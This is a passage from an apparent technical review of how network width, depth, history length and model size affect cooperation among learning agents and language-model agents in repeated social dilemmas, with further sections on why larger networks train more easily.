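The cooperation rate is also a poor measure of success in this version of the snowdrift game. Two players who take turns defecting each get 8 and 2 points in alternate rounds, or 5 on average. They would get the same average from constant cooperation, but they cooperate in only half of their moves. Larger networks could therefore learn to take turns, which would lower the cooperation rate without reducing the payoff.

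McNally and colleagues did not set the network size in either game, so the correlations do not show how size affects cooperation. Cooperation can also affect size. If everyone in a population cooperates, an individual that always cooperates earns as much as one that reciprocates, and it needs no nodes. The penalty then favours smaller networks, so cooperation could be correlated with small networks because it made the extra nodes unnecessary.

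The simulations repeatedly passed through such a phase. Strategies that responded to their opponents spread as cooperation rose, and then unconditional cooperators took over, which were easy to exploit. Defectors and less cooperative conditional strategies could then spread. Average network size and average cooperation both changed during these cycles, so a correlation over all generations mixes the phases.

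Larger networks can also make defection more effective. Some evolved strategies were "false cooperators", which cooperated at first and then switched to defection, though many cooperated again after a long run of defections. Others resembled tit-for-two-tats or win-stay, lose-shift, and some of the win-stay, lose-shift strategies stopped trying to cooperate with opponents that almost always defected. Extra nodes could support either reciprocity or exploitation, which may be why cooperation varied more when networks were larger.

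Errors are another possible reason for the lower average in the prisoner's dilemma. A network's output is a probability that never reaches 0 or 1. McNally and colleagues note that a network can easily keep its output close to one of these values if it always makes the same move, but that conditional strategies make more errors. As calculated earlier, two tit-for-tat players that make errors 1% of the time cooperate in only half of all rounds. Populations of reciprocators can therefore cooperate less than populations of unconditional cooperators, which have simpler networks.

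Network size also combines two kinds of capacity here, because extra nodes can add either processing or memory. Tit-for-tat needs only one processing node, while win-stay, lose-shift needs two because a single weighted sum cannot compute it. Neither strategy needs a memory node. Extra memory nodes may let a population recognise opponents over many rounds, while extra processing nodes may allow more complicated responses to the last round.

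A controlled experiment would give every individual the same fixed number of processing and memory nodes, remove the penalty, and repeat the simulation for each combination. Any difference in cooperation would then result from the chosen network size, though it could still reflect how easily evolution finds a strategy.

### Changing depth separately from width

None of these three experiments tests the effect of depth, because none compares networks with different numbers of layers. Leibo and colleagues changed the number of units, while Dasgupta and Musolesi, like McNally and colleagues, used a single hidden layer throughout.

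For agents that see a few past rounds directly, extra layers add no capacity once the first is wide enough. With N possible histories, one hidden layer of N − 1 ReLU units can produce any output for each history. The units all use the same weighted sum of the inputs, which is different for every history. Each unit switches on at a different value of that sum, so its output weight can adjust the result for the next history without changing the earlier ones. For an agent that sees three rounds, 63 units are enough for all 64 histories. If a second layer made such an agent more cooperative, it would have to be because the layer made training easier.

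Depth could matter more when the agent has to recognise behaviour in images. Its effect would also be fairly easy to test in the games of Leibo and colleagues, because most of the network's parameters are in the first layer. A third hidden layer of 32 units would add only about 3% to the parameter count, while doubling the width of both existing layers would roughly double it.

In small matrix games, the same change has a much larger effect on the parameter count. The playing network of Dasgupta and Musolesi has 642 parameters with one layer of 128 units. Adding a second layer of 128 would raise the total to 17,154. Two layers of 22 units would bring it to 618, close to the original, but each layer would be much narrower. An experimenter who made only one of these comparisons could mistake an effect of width or parameter count for an effect of depth, so a depth sweep in such a game should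 include both comparisons.

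## Experiments on history length and model size in language-model agents

Unlike the agents described so far, which learned the game by playing it, a language-model agent is trained beforehand, and its weights stay fixed during the game. In each round it receives a prompt with the rules and a list of past moves, and it replies with text that ends in its next move. Experimenters vary its memory by changing how many past rounds the prompt lists.

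Varying the history length given to a language model avoids some problems of the earlier memory sweeps, because the network stays the same size and a longer history adds no table entries to learn. But it also changes what the results mean. A Q-learner trained with a longer window can learn to ignore the older rounds, whereas a language model with fixed weights responds to a longer history in a way that depends on its earlier training. If it then cooperates less, the same architecture might still cooperate after different training. This kind of history sweep therefore measures how an already trained model reacts to more evidence, rather than its capacity or learnability.

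### Cooperation with 0 to 80 visible rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied the number of visible rounds in nine steps from 0 to 80. Two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with three runs per setting. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, told each agent to maximise its long-run payoff, and asked it to reason in writing before choosing. The study covered seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and four games:

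- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 200 points for mutual cooperation, 100 for mutual defection and 300 for defecting alone.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or pay it into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
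- In the trust game, each player gets 10 points for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection, and a player can get 20 by defecting alone.

With these prisoner's dilemma payoffs, grim trigger is stable if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, so 99% gives the agents ample reason to reciprocate. The table shows cooperation rates for some of the 28 pairs of model and game:

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
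|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, prisoner's dilemma | 2.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 100.0% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 21.8% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |

Across seven models, cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 2.7% to 81.7% with no history and were at least 99% with one round of history. Five of the models stayed at or very near 100% at every longer history, while GPT-OSS-20B fell to 20.6%.

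Liu and colleagues report that longer history lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 pairs. They called a pair immune if it kept cooperation at 95% or more and counted all the others as declining, without testing each pair for a decline. The trust game with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B counts as immune although it dipped to 90.2%. The count is still fairly reliable, because all 18 pairs cooperated less with 80 rounds than with two, and 15 of them fell by more than 20 percentage points. The other three all involve Mistral-7B, which lost only 3 points in the trust game.

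In the traveler's dilemma, the cooperation rate can fall sharply even when claims change only slightly. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's rate fell from 88.9% with two rounds of history to 8.0% with 80, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points, so it must mostly have switched from claiming 5 to claiming 4. Cooperation did collapse in GPT-OSS-120B, whose average payoff fell from 4.77 to 2.43, close to the 2 points that players get when both make the lowest claim.

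### The jump from no history to one round

The opening moves cast doubt on reciprocity as the explanation for the jump in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when agents can see one past round. In round 1, no agent has a past round to look at, whatever its window. If the Gemma agents with a one-round window had opened the way the zero-history agents usually played, nearly all six opening moves in the three runs would have been defections. But two defections among the roughly 3,000 moves would have lowered the published cooperation rate from 100.0% to 99.9%. The agents must therefore have cooperated almost from the start, before they had any evidence about each other.

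Differences between the prompts might explain this. Each prompt states how many rounds the agent can see. An agent without history might also read that it is in round 250 but see no record of the first 249, which could make it play differently from an agent in round 1.

The jump nearly disappeared when Liu and colleagues asked the models for a move without written reasoning. With no history, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 87% to 100%, and four of the seven models cooperated in every round. This cooperation, like that of the memoryless Q-learners, cannot have been reciprocity.

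### Testing why longer histories lower cooperation

Liu and colleagues suggest that a long record keeps old conflicts in the prompt. An occasional defection provokes retaliation. With a two-round window, both moves soon drop out, but with an 80-round window they stay for 80 rounds. The model is then given a history full of defections and tends to continue the pattern.

To separate the content of the history from its length, they kept the list at 80 rounds but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. These are the cooperation rates in the trust game:

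| Model | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real | 80 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 84.0% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 36.3% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 97.4% | 31.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 87.9% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 45.4% | 28.5% | 34.8% |

All five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with either 80 real rounds or two real rounds alone. The length of the list therefore cannot explain the decline by itself, and a long record can raise cooperation if the play it records is cooperative enough.

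The content of the invented rounds also mattered in the traveler's dilemma. With two real rounds and 78 invented ones, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 41.8% of moves when the invented rounds were all cooperative, but in 3.1% when they mixed the highest and lowest claims. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully in both cases, so models differ in how much a history with uncooperative moves affects them.

Written reasoning made the decline worse in some cases. In the trust game with 80 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of moves with reasoning and 100.0% without. Liu and colleagues highlight the game with the largest difference for each model. Across all 28 pairs of model and game at 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, the same in seven and lower in four. In one of those four, the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed in 53.0% of its moves with reasoning and in none without.

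Some models simply made the same move at nearly every history length when they did not reason in writing. Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated in the traveler's dilemma and almost never in the public goods game. A model that ignores the record cannot be put off by it, so these flat curves may reflect a lack of response to history and not a more forgiving response. (The no-reasoning results for three visible rounds are out of line with their neighbours and close to the results with reasoning, which suggests a mix-up.)

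GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation declined with or without written reasoning. Without it, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 96.8% with two rounds to 25.3% with 80. However, the GPT-OSS models are trained to reason before they answer, so they may have reasoned even when told to output only a move.

In another test, a copy of each model that saw two rounds of history played the trust game against a copy that saw 80. The copy with the longer history cooperated less for all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Two tit-for-tat players would have almost identical cooperation rates, because each repeats the other's previous move, so at least one copy in each pair was not playing tit-for-tat.

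The agent with 80 rounds was always player 2, which matters because the published rules treat the two players differently. Defecting against a cooperator gives one player 20 points instead of 10, but gives the other 6 instead of 10. The reported payoffs fit a symmetric game better, so this difference may exist only in the description. Swapping the roles would settle whether it is real.

In three-player public goods games, the results varied more by model. A lone GPT-OSS-20B agent with two rounds of history contributed in 37.7% of its moves, while its two partners with 80 rounds contributed in 5.0%. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, the figures were 90.7% and 89.8%. Mixed groups of Llama agents contributed more than groups in which every agent had a short history, so a long-memory member does not always reduce the others' contributions.

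### Fine-tuning on forward-looking reasoning

Liu and colleagues noticed that models that kept cooperating wrote more about the future. They counted words such as "long-term" and "reputation" against words such as "risk" and "exploit". With 80 rounds visible, forward-looking words made up 50% of the counted words in the immune pairs and 34% in the others. But a model that has decided to cooperate will naturally write about the benefits of cooperation, so the words may result from the choice rather than cause it.

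To test this, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. These are the cooperation rates with 80 rounds of history:

| Game | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
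| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

The change carried over to three games not in the training data. It was less reliable in the traveler's dilemma, where 12% to 25% of runs still collapsed at some history lengths.

The model may simply have learned to cooperate from the training examples, rather than to reason about the future. Liu and colleagues selected the examples without regard to the final move, but 98% of those chosen for forward-looking reasoning ended in cooperation. A useful control would be to train a second copy on texts that also end in cooperation but do not mention the future.

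Whether Mistral-7B learned to reciprocate or to always cooperate, it was already large enough to cooperate with 80 rounds in its prompt. Its earlier failure came from its weights, not from a limit of its architecture. This does not show that it was large enough to reciprocate, because a model that always cooperates can ignore the earlier rounds.

### Why self-play says little about reciprocity

The same doubt applies to most of the high cooperation rates in the study, because each agent played against a copy of itself. A few games against a player that always defects would show which agents reciprocate.

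The invented histories come closer to testing reciprocity, because changing the record changed what the agents did. But they changed both players' past moves at once, so an agent would cooperate more whether it was rewarding its partner's cooperation or merely continuing its own earlier behaviour. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because Han and colleagues found a similar tendency in other language models. Changing only the partner's moves would distinguish the two explanations.

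Three runs per setting is also a small sample when play can settle into very different patterns. For groups of GPT-OSS-20B agents with 80 rounds of history, Liu and colleagues report a contribution rate of 5.2% with a standard deviation of 0.4 in one table, and 21.2% with a standard deviation of 22.3 in another. Two runs near 5% and one near 53% would produce the second result. The large declines appear in too many models and games to be chance, but the exact shape of any one curve is uncertain.

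### People and agents with assigned personalities

Liu and colleagues compare their findings with an experiment on people, *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), in which 368 students played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. In each round, a computer paired them anonymously at random and showed them their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 encounters with that partner. The students could not recognise one another, so they knew a partner's past only from this display.

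Without any history, cooperation among the students fell to about 10%. It was highest with a history of two encounters, at about 60% over the last 70 rounds, significantly more than with none or four. Between 70% and 80% of the students cooperated conditionally, so this experiment provides much more direct evidence of reciprocity than the language-model games.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. The more mutual cooperation students could see, the less likely they were to break it. But past defections weighed more heavily than past cooperation, and this mattered more with longer histories. In their fitted model, if a partner cooperated in n of the last L encounters, a conditional cooperator cooperates with probability

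(n/L)^(0.0969L) × (1 − 0.3001^L).

If the partner always cooperated, this probability rises from 91% with two encounters to 99% with four. If the partner cooperated half the time, it falls from 80% to 76%.

The resemblance to the language models is limited. The students never saw more than four encounters, and with four their cooperation still ended above 50%. They had the record on screen, so its length hardly overwhelmed them. The experiment supports the idea that past defections can outweigh past cooperation, but it did not test what people would do with 80 rounds.

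In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) found that history had almost no effect on average cooperation between language-model agents. Pairs of Llama-3.2-3B agents played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with ten trials for every pairing of 16 personality types. Each prompt described the agent's own personality and named its opponent's. Average cooperation was about 49% with or without the record of past rounds.

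One reason may be that the personality descriptions largely determined the agents' behaviour. Agents assigned a "feeling" type cooperated in 76% of moves, and those assigned a "thinking" type in 22%. The prompt also told the agents to answer without explaining their choice. In Liu and colleagues' experiments without reasoning, removing a short history similarly made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

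The agents may have used history even though the average did not change. A record could make an agent more cooperative towards cooperators and less cooperative towards defectors, and the two changes could cancel out. Measuring contingency would show whether this happened.

Qiu placed 50 agents in a network and added to each agent's prompt the share of its neighbours that had cooperated in the last round. Removing this line cut cooperation from about 45% to about 25%, even though removing the full record of a pair's moves had barely changed average cooperation.

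### Comparing models by size

Changing the size of a language-model agent means switching to a different model, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. In their game, two agents acted as sellers and repeatedly set prices. The agents did not know how demand depended on price, but they saw up to 100 past rounds and their own most recent plan. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

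| Pair of agents | Average final price | Above the competitive price | Rounds to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 32 billion parameters | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One 32 billion, one 14 billion | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |

The smaller partner barely changed the final price but more than doubled the time to reach it. If every run had stopped after 400 rounds, an experimenter might have concluded that the mixed pair could not sustain high prices. Keppo and colleagues report that the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Their summary of results includes no pair of smaller models, so it does not show whether the smaller model could reach high prices without a larger one to follow. High prices are also not evidence of reciprocity, as the memoryless pricing agents showed.

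The study by Liu and colleagues includes two sizes from one family, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Their cooperation rates with written reasoning were:

| Game | 20B, 2 rounds | 120B, 2 rounds | 20B, 80 rounds | 120B, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 100.0% | 20.6% | 100.0% |
| Public goods game | 43.5% | 75.4% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
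| Traveler's dilemma | 42.0% | 92.8% | 2.7% | 12.6% |
| Trust game | 28.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 7.3% |

With two rounds of history, the larger model cooperated more in every game. With 80 rounds, its advantage was large only in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the measured gain from using the larger model could be 64 percentage points or 4, depending on the history length. Without history, the larger model cooperated less than the smaller one in three of the four games, so it was not more cooperative by default.

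Two model sizes are too few to show a threshold, and adding models from other families does not produce a clear trend. In the 80-round trust game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated in 98.3% of moves, while Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B each cooperated in less than 8%. Among Qiu's small models, average cooperation was 49% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 30% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

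Such comparisons don't separate the effects of size from those of training. Developers pre-train their models on different texts and fine-tune them on different examples of good answers, which can affect how a model interprets a game and whether it favours cooperation. Even within a family, a developer may train the larger model for longer, or train the smaller one to imitate it. Training can differ just as much between two models of the same size. The 32-billion-parameter agents of Keppo and colleagues use a version of Qwen2.5 trained to imitate the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is specialised for programming.

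A proper size sweep would compare models of several sizes with the same pre-training data and fine-tuning. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, and their main qualitative findings held. This makes the findings more general but does not isolate the effect of size.

Training can affect cooperation much more than model size does. In the public goods game with 80 rounds of history, fine-tuning on 1,751 examples raised Mistral-7B's contribution rate by almost 50 percentage points. In the same setting, the two GPT-OSS models' contribution rates differed by about 1 point, although one model is roughly six times as large as the other.

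## Why larger networks can be easier to train

Training can fail to find a solution even when a network has ample capacity to represent it, and adding units often makes success more likely. The clearest evidence comes from Conway's Game of Life, a task outside game theory. Researchers can specify by hand a network just large enough to solve it, so any benefit from a larger network comes from easier training rather than added capacity.

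### A solution that training rarely finds

The Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is alive in the next step, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell is dead. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) trained networks to predict the next grid from the current one.

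Their smallest network for one step has 25 parameters, and they found values for all of them by hand. Let N be the number of live neighbours and c the cell itself (1 if alive, 0 if dead). Two filters compute

a = ReLU(N + 0.1c − 3) and b = ReLU(N + c − 2).

The next unit computes ReLU(b − 10a), and a final unit converts the result into a probability close to 0 or 1.

| Live neighbours | Cell now | a | b | ReLU(b − 10a) |
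|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | alive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | dead | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | alive | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | dead | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | alive | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

(This is the smallest network of the ordinary kind. A reviewer pointed out that an unusual activation function and a direct connection from input to output would allow a smaller one.)

Springer and Kenyon then trained 64 networks of each size from random initial weights, showing each one a million boards. They counted a run as successful only if the network learned to predict every board perfectly. Only 3 of the 64 smallest networks succeeded. Two stacked copies of the hand-made solution can predict two steps, but none of the 64 smallest two-step networks learned to do so.

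Larger networks did better. Springer and Kenyon describe size by how many times more filters a network has than the smallest one, but the number of parameters grows faster than that, because each filter also receives more inputs. The parameter counts below follow from their architecture:

| Steps predicted | Smallest network | Successes at that size | Filters needed for over 50% success | Parameters at that size |
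|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 parameters | 3 of 64 | 3 times the minimum | 85 |
| 2 | 48 parameters | 0 of 64 | 4 times the minimum | 453 |
| 3 | 71 parameters | 0 of 64 | more than 24 times | more than 24,000 |

For three steps, even a network with about 350 times as many parameters as necessary did not learn reliably. The same was true for four and five steps. The difficulty did not rise steadily, and the largest four-step networks did better than the three-step ones. Springer and Kenyon suspect this may be noise or a quirk of the data.

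The smallest networks were also sensitive to their initial weights. Springer and Kenyon took the initial weights of one successful network, flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights and retrained it, 128 times for each number of flips. With a single flip, training failed about 20% of the time. The success rate fell below 50% only after four to six flips, so a start with three flips was still about ten times as likely to succeed as a new random one. When they instead flipped one sign in the trained solution, about 90% of the networks failed to relearn the task. These results come from one successful set of initial weights, and another might be more or less robust.

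### Other ways to help the smallest network

If the smallest network fails because of training, changing the training should help it without any extra units. The training data did make some difference. In the main experiment, the share of live cells varied from board to board. When Springer and Kenyon fixed it at 35%, 14% of the smallest networks succeeded, about twice the rate at 40% and three times the rate at 30%. They suggest that the best density is about 38%, because that leaves the most live cells on the next board, giving the network many examples of births and survivals. The peak may be less sharp than it looks, since with 128 runs these rates mean about 18 successes at 35% and 9 at 40%.

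Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, trained a 23-parameter version without the final unit on boards with 38% live cells. With Adam, the optimiser Springer and Kenyon had used, 24 of 100 runs succeeded. When they replaced ReLU with tanh in the first layer, 89 succeeded. They had constructed solutions by hand for both versions, so the gap was not due to capacity. For two steps, the tanh networks succeeded in 15% of runs on random boards and 68% on a single board designed to contain informative patterns. No network of minimal size learned three steps.

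Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, compared ten activation functions, the functions that units apply to their weighted sums. The best was a quadratic polynomial whose coefficients the network learns. These are some of their results for networks with the minimum number of filters:

| Activation function | Parameters trained | Successful runs |
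|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Tanh | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| Polynomial, coefficients fixed | 25 | 78% of 128 |
| Polynomial, later weights fixed | 29 | 128 of 128 |
| Polynomial, everything trained | 34 | 128 of 128 |

Three polynomials with three coefficients each add 9 parameters to the original 25, and fixing the five weights and biases of the later layers leaves 29 to train. The parameter counts are consistent except for the ReLU network with three times the filters, where the reported figure is 69 but the architecture gives 85. The ReLU result agrees with the earlier study, because all 16 runs would fail 46% of the time if the true success rate were 3 in 64.

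Tanh networks failed in all of Ahmed and Davis's runs but succeeded in 89% of Bibin and Dereventsov's. Ahmed and Davis applied tanh in both hidden layers and used a different final unit, but their network could still solve the task with Bibin and Dereventsov's hand-made weights and a suitable final threshold. So the size at which a network starts to learn reliably depends on many details of training, even when the size needed to represent the solution stays the same.

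The activation function can also change how many hidden units a network needs to represent a strategy. Win-stay, lose-shift needs two hidden ReLU units, as calculated earlier, but only one unit that squares its input. If x and y are the two players' moves, coded as +1 or −1, then (x + y)² is 4 when the moves match and 0 when they differ. Changing the activation function to help a small agent learn to reciprocate may therefore also increase its capacity.

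### More chances of a lucky start

Large networks may be easier to train because they contain more small networks, which makes it more likely that at least one starts with good weights by chance. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed this explanation in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network with 266,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values, and trained the reduced network again. They repeated this until few weights were left.

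The reduced network kept 21% of the full network's weights and reached its lowest validation error 38% sooner. When Frankle and Carbin gave the reduced network new random initial weights, it took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation error as it had with the original ones, and it was half a percentage point less accurate on new images. They call a subnetwork with such favourable initial weights a "winning ticket".

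The experiment supports a narrower claim than a capacity sweep requires. Even with new initial weights, the reduced networks fitted the training images perfectly as long as at least 5% of the weights remained. The lucky start improved speed and accuracy on new images but did not determine whether a small network could learn at all. Frankle and Carbin also distinguish the claim that large networks contain winning tickets from the claim that having more winning tickets makes large networks easier to train, which they describe as an untested conjecture.

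The Game of Life results allow a rough check of the lottery explanation. The smallest one-step network succeeds with a probability of 3/64. A network with three times the filters contains three such networks that share no filters, and the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 13%. If the smaller networks can share filters, there are 45 of them, because each uses two of the six first-layer filters and one of the three second-layer filters. The chance that at least one of 45 independent attempts succeeds is 88%. The larger network's observed success rate was above 50%. This is consistent with the lottery explanation, but only because the explanation does not specify how far overlapping subnetworks count as separate chances. The calculation also ignores interference from the other filters during training.

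Later work gives stronger evidence that lucky subnetworks exist than that they play a role in training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes an earlier result in which a large, untrained image network already contained a subnetwork as accurate as a smaller trained network. Researchers found the subnetwork with a dedicated search algorithm, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would have used it. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) found that winning tickets in a small logical task started out close to the features the network eventually learned.

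A similar effect could help agents learn win-stay, lose-shift, although this is an inference from the structure of the network. Suppose the ReLU units start with random weights and no bias. Each unit is then active after either CC or DD, but not both, and after either CD or DC, but not both. With two units, all four outcomes activate at least one unit only if the two start on opposite pairs, which happens a quarter of the time. With h units the probability is (1 − 2/2ʰ)²:

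| Hidden units | Probability that every outcome activates a unit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 8 | 98% |

After an outcome that activates no hidden unit, the agent cannot adjust its hidden weights. An agent whose initial weights cause this problem can still recover, because other outcomes also change its weights. But the problem is less likely with eight hidden units than with two, because one active unit is enough to avoid it. Extra units also help if some "die", meaning they become inactive for every input and stop learning.

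### Fewer places to get stuck

Another explanation is that larger networks are less likely to get stuck in local minima. Gradient training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. It stops at a point where every small change increases the error, even if a much better solution exists elsewhere. Extra units add directions in which the weights can change, and one of these may reduce the error.

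Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured this with a network that had to reproduce the output of another network. The target had k ReLU units, so a learner with k units could match it exactly. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes:

| Units in the target | Stuck with no extra units | Stuck with one extra unit | Stuck with two extra units |
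|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | 0% |

For the largest of these targets, 18 units were enough to represent the target, but 90% of training runs failed at that size, and adding two units eliminated the failures. Safran and Shamir verified that the failed runs had ended close to true local minima, so longer training would not have helped.

An extra unit can help because a unit can be split into two halves that together compute what it computed before. The error stays the same, but training can now move the halves in different directions. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that in this kind of problem, the split makes it possible to reduce the error from any poor minimum if the units' weights meet a technical condition. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima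 in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove a related result for minima with a symmetric pattern of weights and find that less symmetric minima require more extra units.

Extra width does not remove every poor minimum. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs one that remains however many units are added, in networks whose output weights are all positive. Splitting a unit in such a network does not help it escape the minimum. Training may seldom end there, but the proof that this minimum exists rules out a general guarantee that enough width will work.

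These results all concern a fixed target, whereas the best reply in a social dilemma changes with the co-player. Mutual defection also differs from a poor local minimum, because defecting is the best reply to a co-player that always defects, and a perfectly trained agent of any size would do it. Extra units might still help an agent learn to reciprocate with a co-player that rewards reciprocity.

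### One learning rate for every width

Experimenters who vary the width often keep every other setting the same, including the learning rate. The best learning rate usually depends on the width, so a single rate favours some networks over others.

If a unit receives inputs of typical size 1, the learning rate affects it more when it has more inputs. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, and these moves tend to push the unit's weighted sum in the same direction. With a learning rate of 0.001, one update changes the sum by about 0.032 with 32 inputs and about 0.512 with 512. The wider network's output therefore changes 16 times as much per update at the same learning rate.

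*Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) reports experiments in which, as expected, the best learning rate fell as hidden layers grew wider. A rate tuned at a hidden size of 128 worked poorly at sizes above 256. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that, for networks without activation functions, the best rate shifts towards zero as width increases.

The direction of the bias depends on which agent the experimenter tuned the learning rate for. If the rate suits the widest agent, the narrow ones take steps that are too small and may run out of training time. Cooperation could then appear to need a large network. If the rate suits the narrowest agent, the wide ones may become unstable, and the sweep could show no benefit from width or even a decline.

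A remedy is to adjust the learning rate to the width. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, does this so that one update changes the output of each layer by about the same amount at every width. With Adam, the first layer keeps the base rate, because the number of inputs to the agent does not change. In every later layer, muP divides the rate by the number of inputs to that layer. In the example above, the rate in these layers would be 16 times smaller with 512 units than with 32. muP also adjusts the size of the initial weights. With plain gradient descent, the learning rate needs no such division, and muP changes only the initial weights of the output layer.

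*Tensor Programs V* (2022) uses muP to tune a small network and transfer the settings to a large one. muP can also make comparisons between networks of different widths fairer. *LpWM* (2026), a study of networks that learn to predict their environment, applies it in its width sweep because using a single learning rate would make it hard to separate the effect of width from how well each network was trained.

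The correction is imperfect. In *LpWM*, the best rate still occasionally changed with width. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which the transfer worked mainly early in training unless the experimenters also adjusted weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), training became unstable when the rate was carried over to very large networks. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) finds that a badly tuned base rate harms muP more than some alternatives.

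In a social dilemma, the learning rate can affect which outcome agents reach as well as how fast they reach it. Under one exploration rule, Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless Q-learners often cooperated at a low learning rate but never at a high one. Their agents used tables, so the result does not carry over directly to neural networks. But if a wider network behaves like one with a higher learning rate, varying the width could change how often agents cooperate, even after they have all finished learning. muP would be a natural way to test this inference.

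### When larger networks train worse

In deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, larger networks have often done worse than smaller ones. *Mind the GAP!* (2025) reports that making every layer four times as large reduced the performance of an agent that learns from pixels. The problem was mainly in the layers that combine the features extracted from the image. The enlarged network attended to irrelevant background and failed to combine useful features. Supplying higher-level features did not solve the problem.

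This matters for the games of Leibo and colleagues, because their agents also learned from images. But in both games, their larger networks learned more of the harder behaviour, and a general failure to train would probably have led to less of it.

Added depth causes a different problem because the learning signal passes backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. With a factor of 0.8, the signal keeps 41% of its strength after four layers but less than 0.1% after 32. With a factor of 1.1, it grows about 21-fold over 32 layers. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that width can also destabilise training unless experimenters adjust the initial weights.

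Several architectural changes keep the signal under control. Normalisation rescales the activity in a layer to a standard range. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the signal can bypass the layer. *On residual network depth* (2025) also describes methods that avoid normalisation by scaling down what each layer adds, for instance in proportion to one over the square root of the depth.

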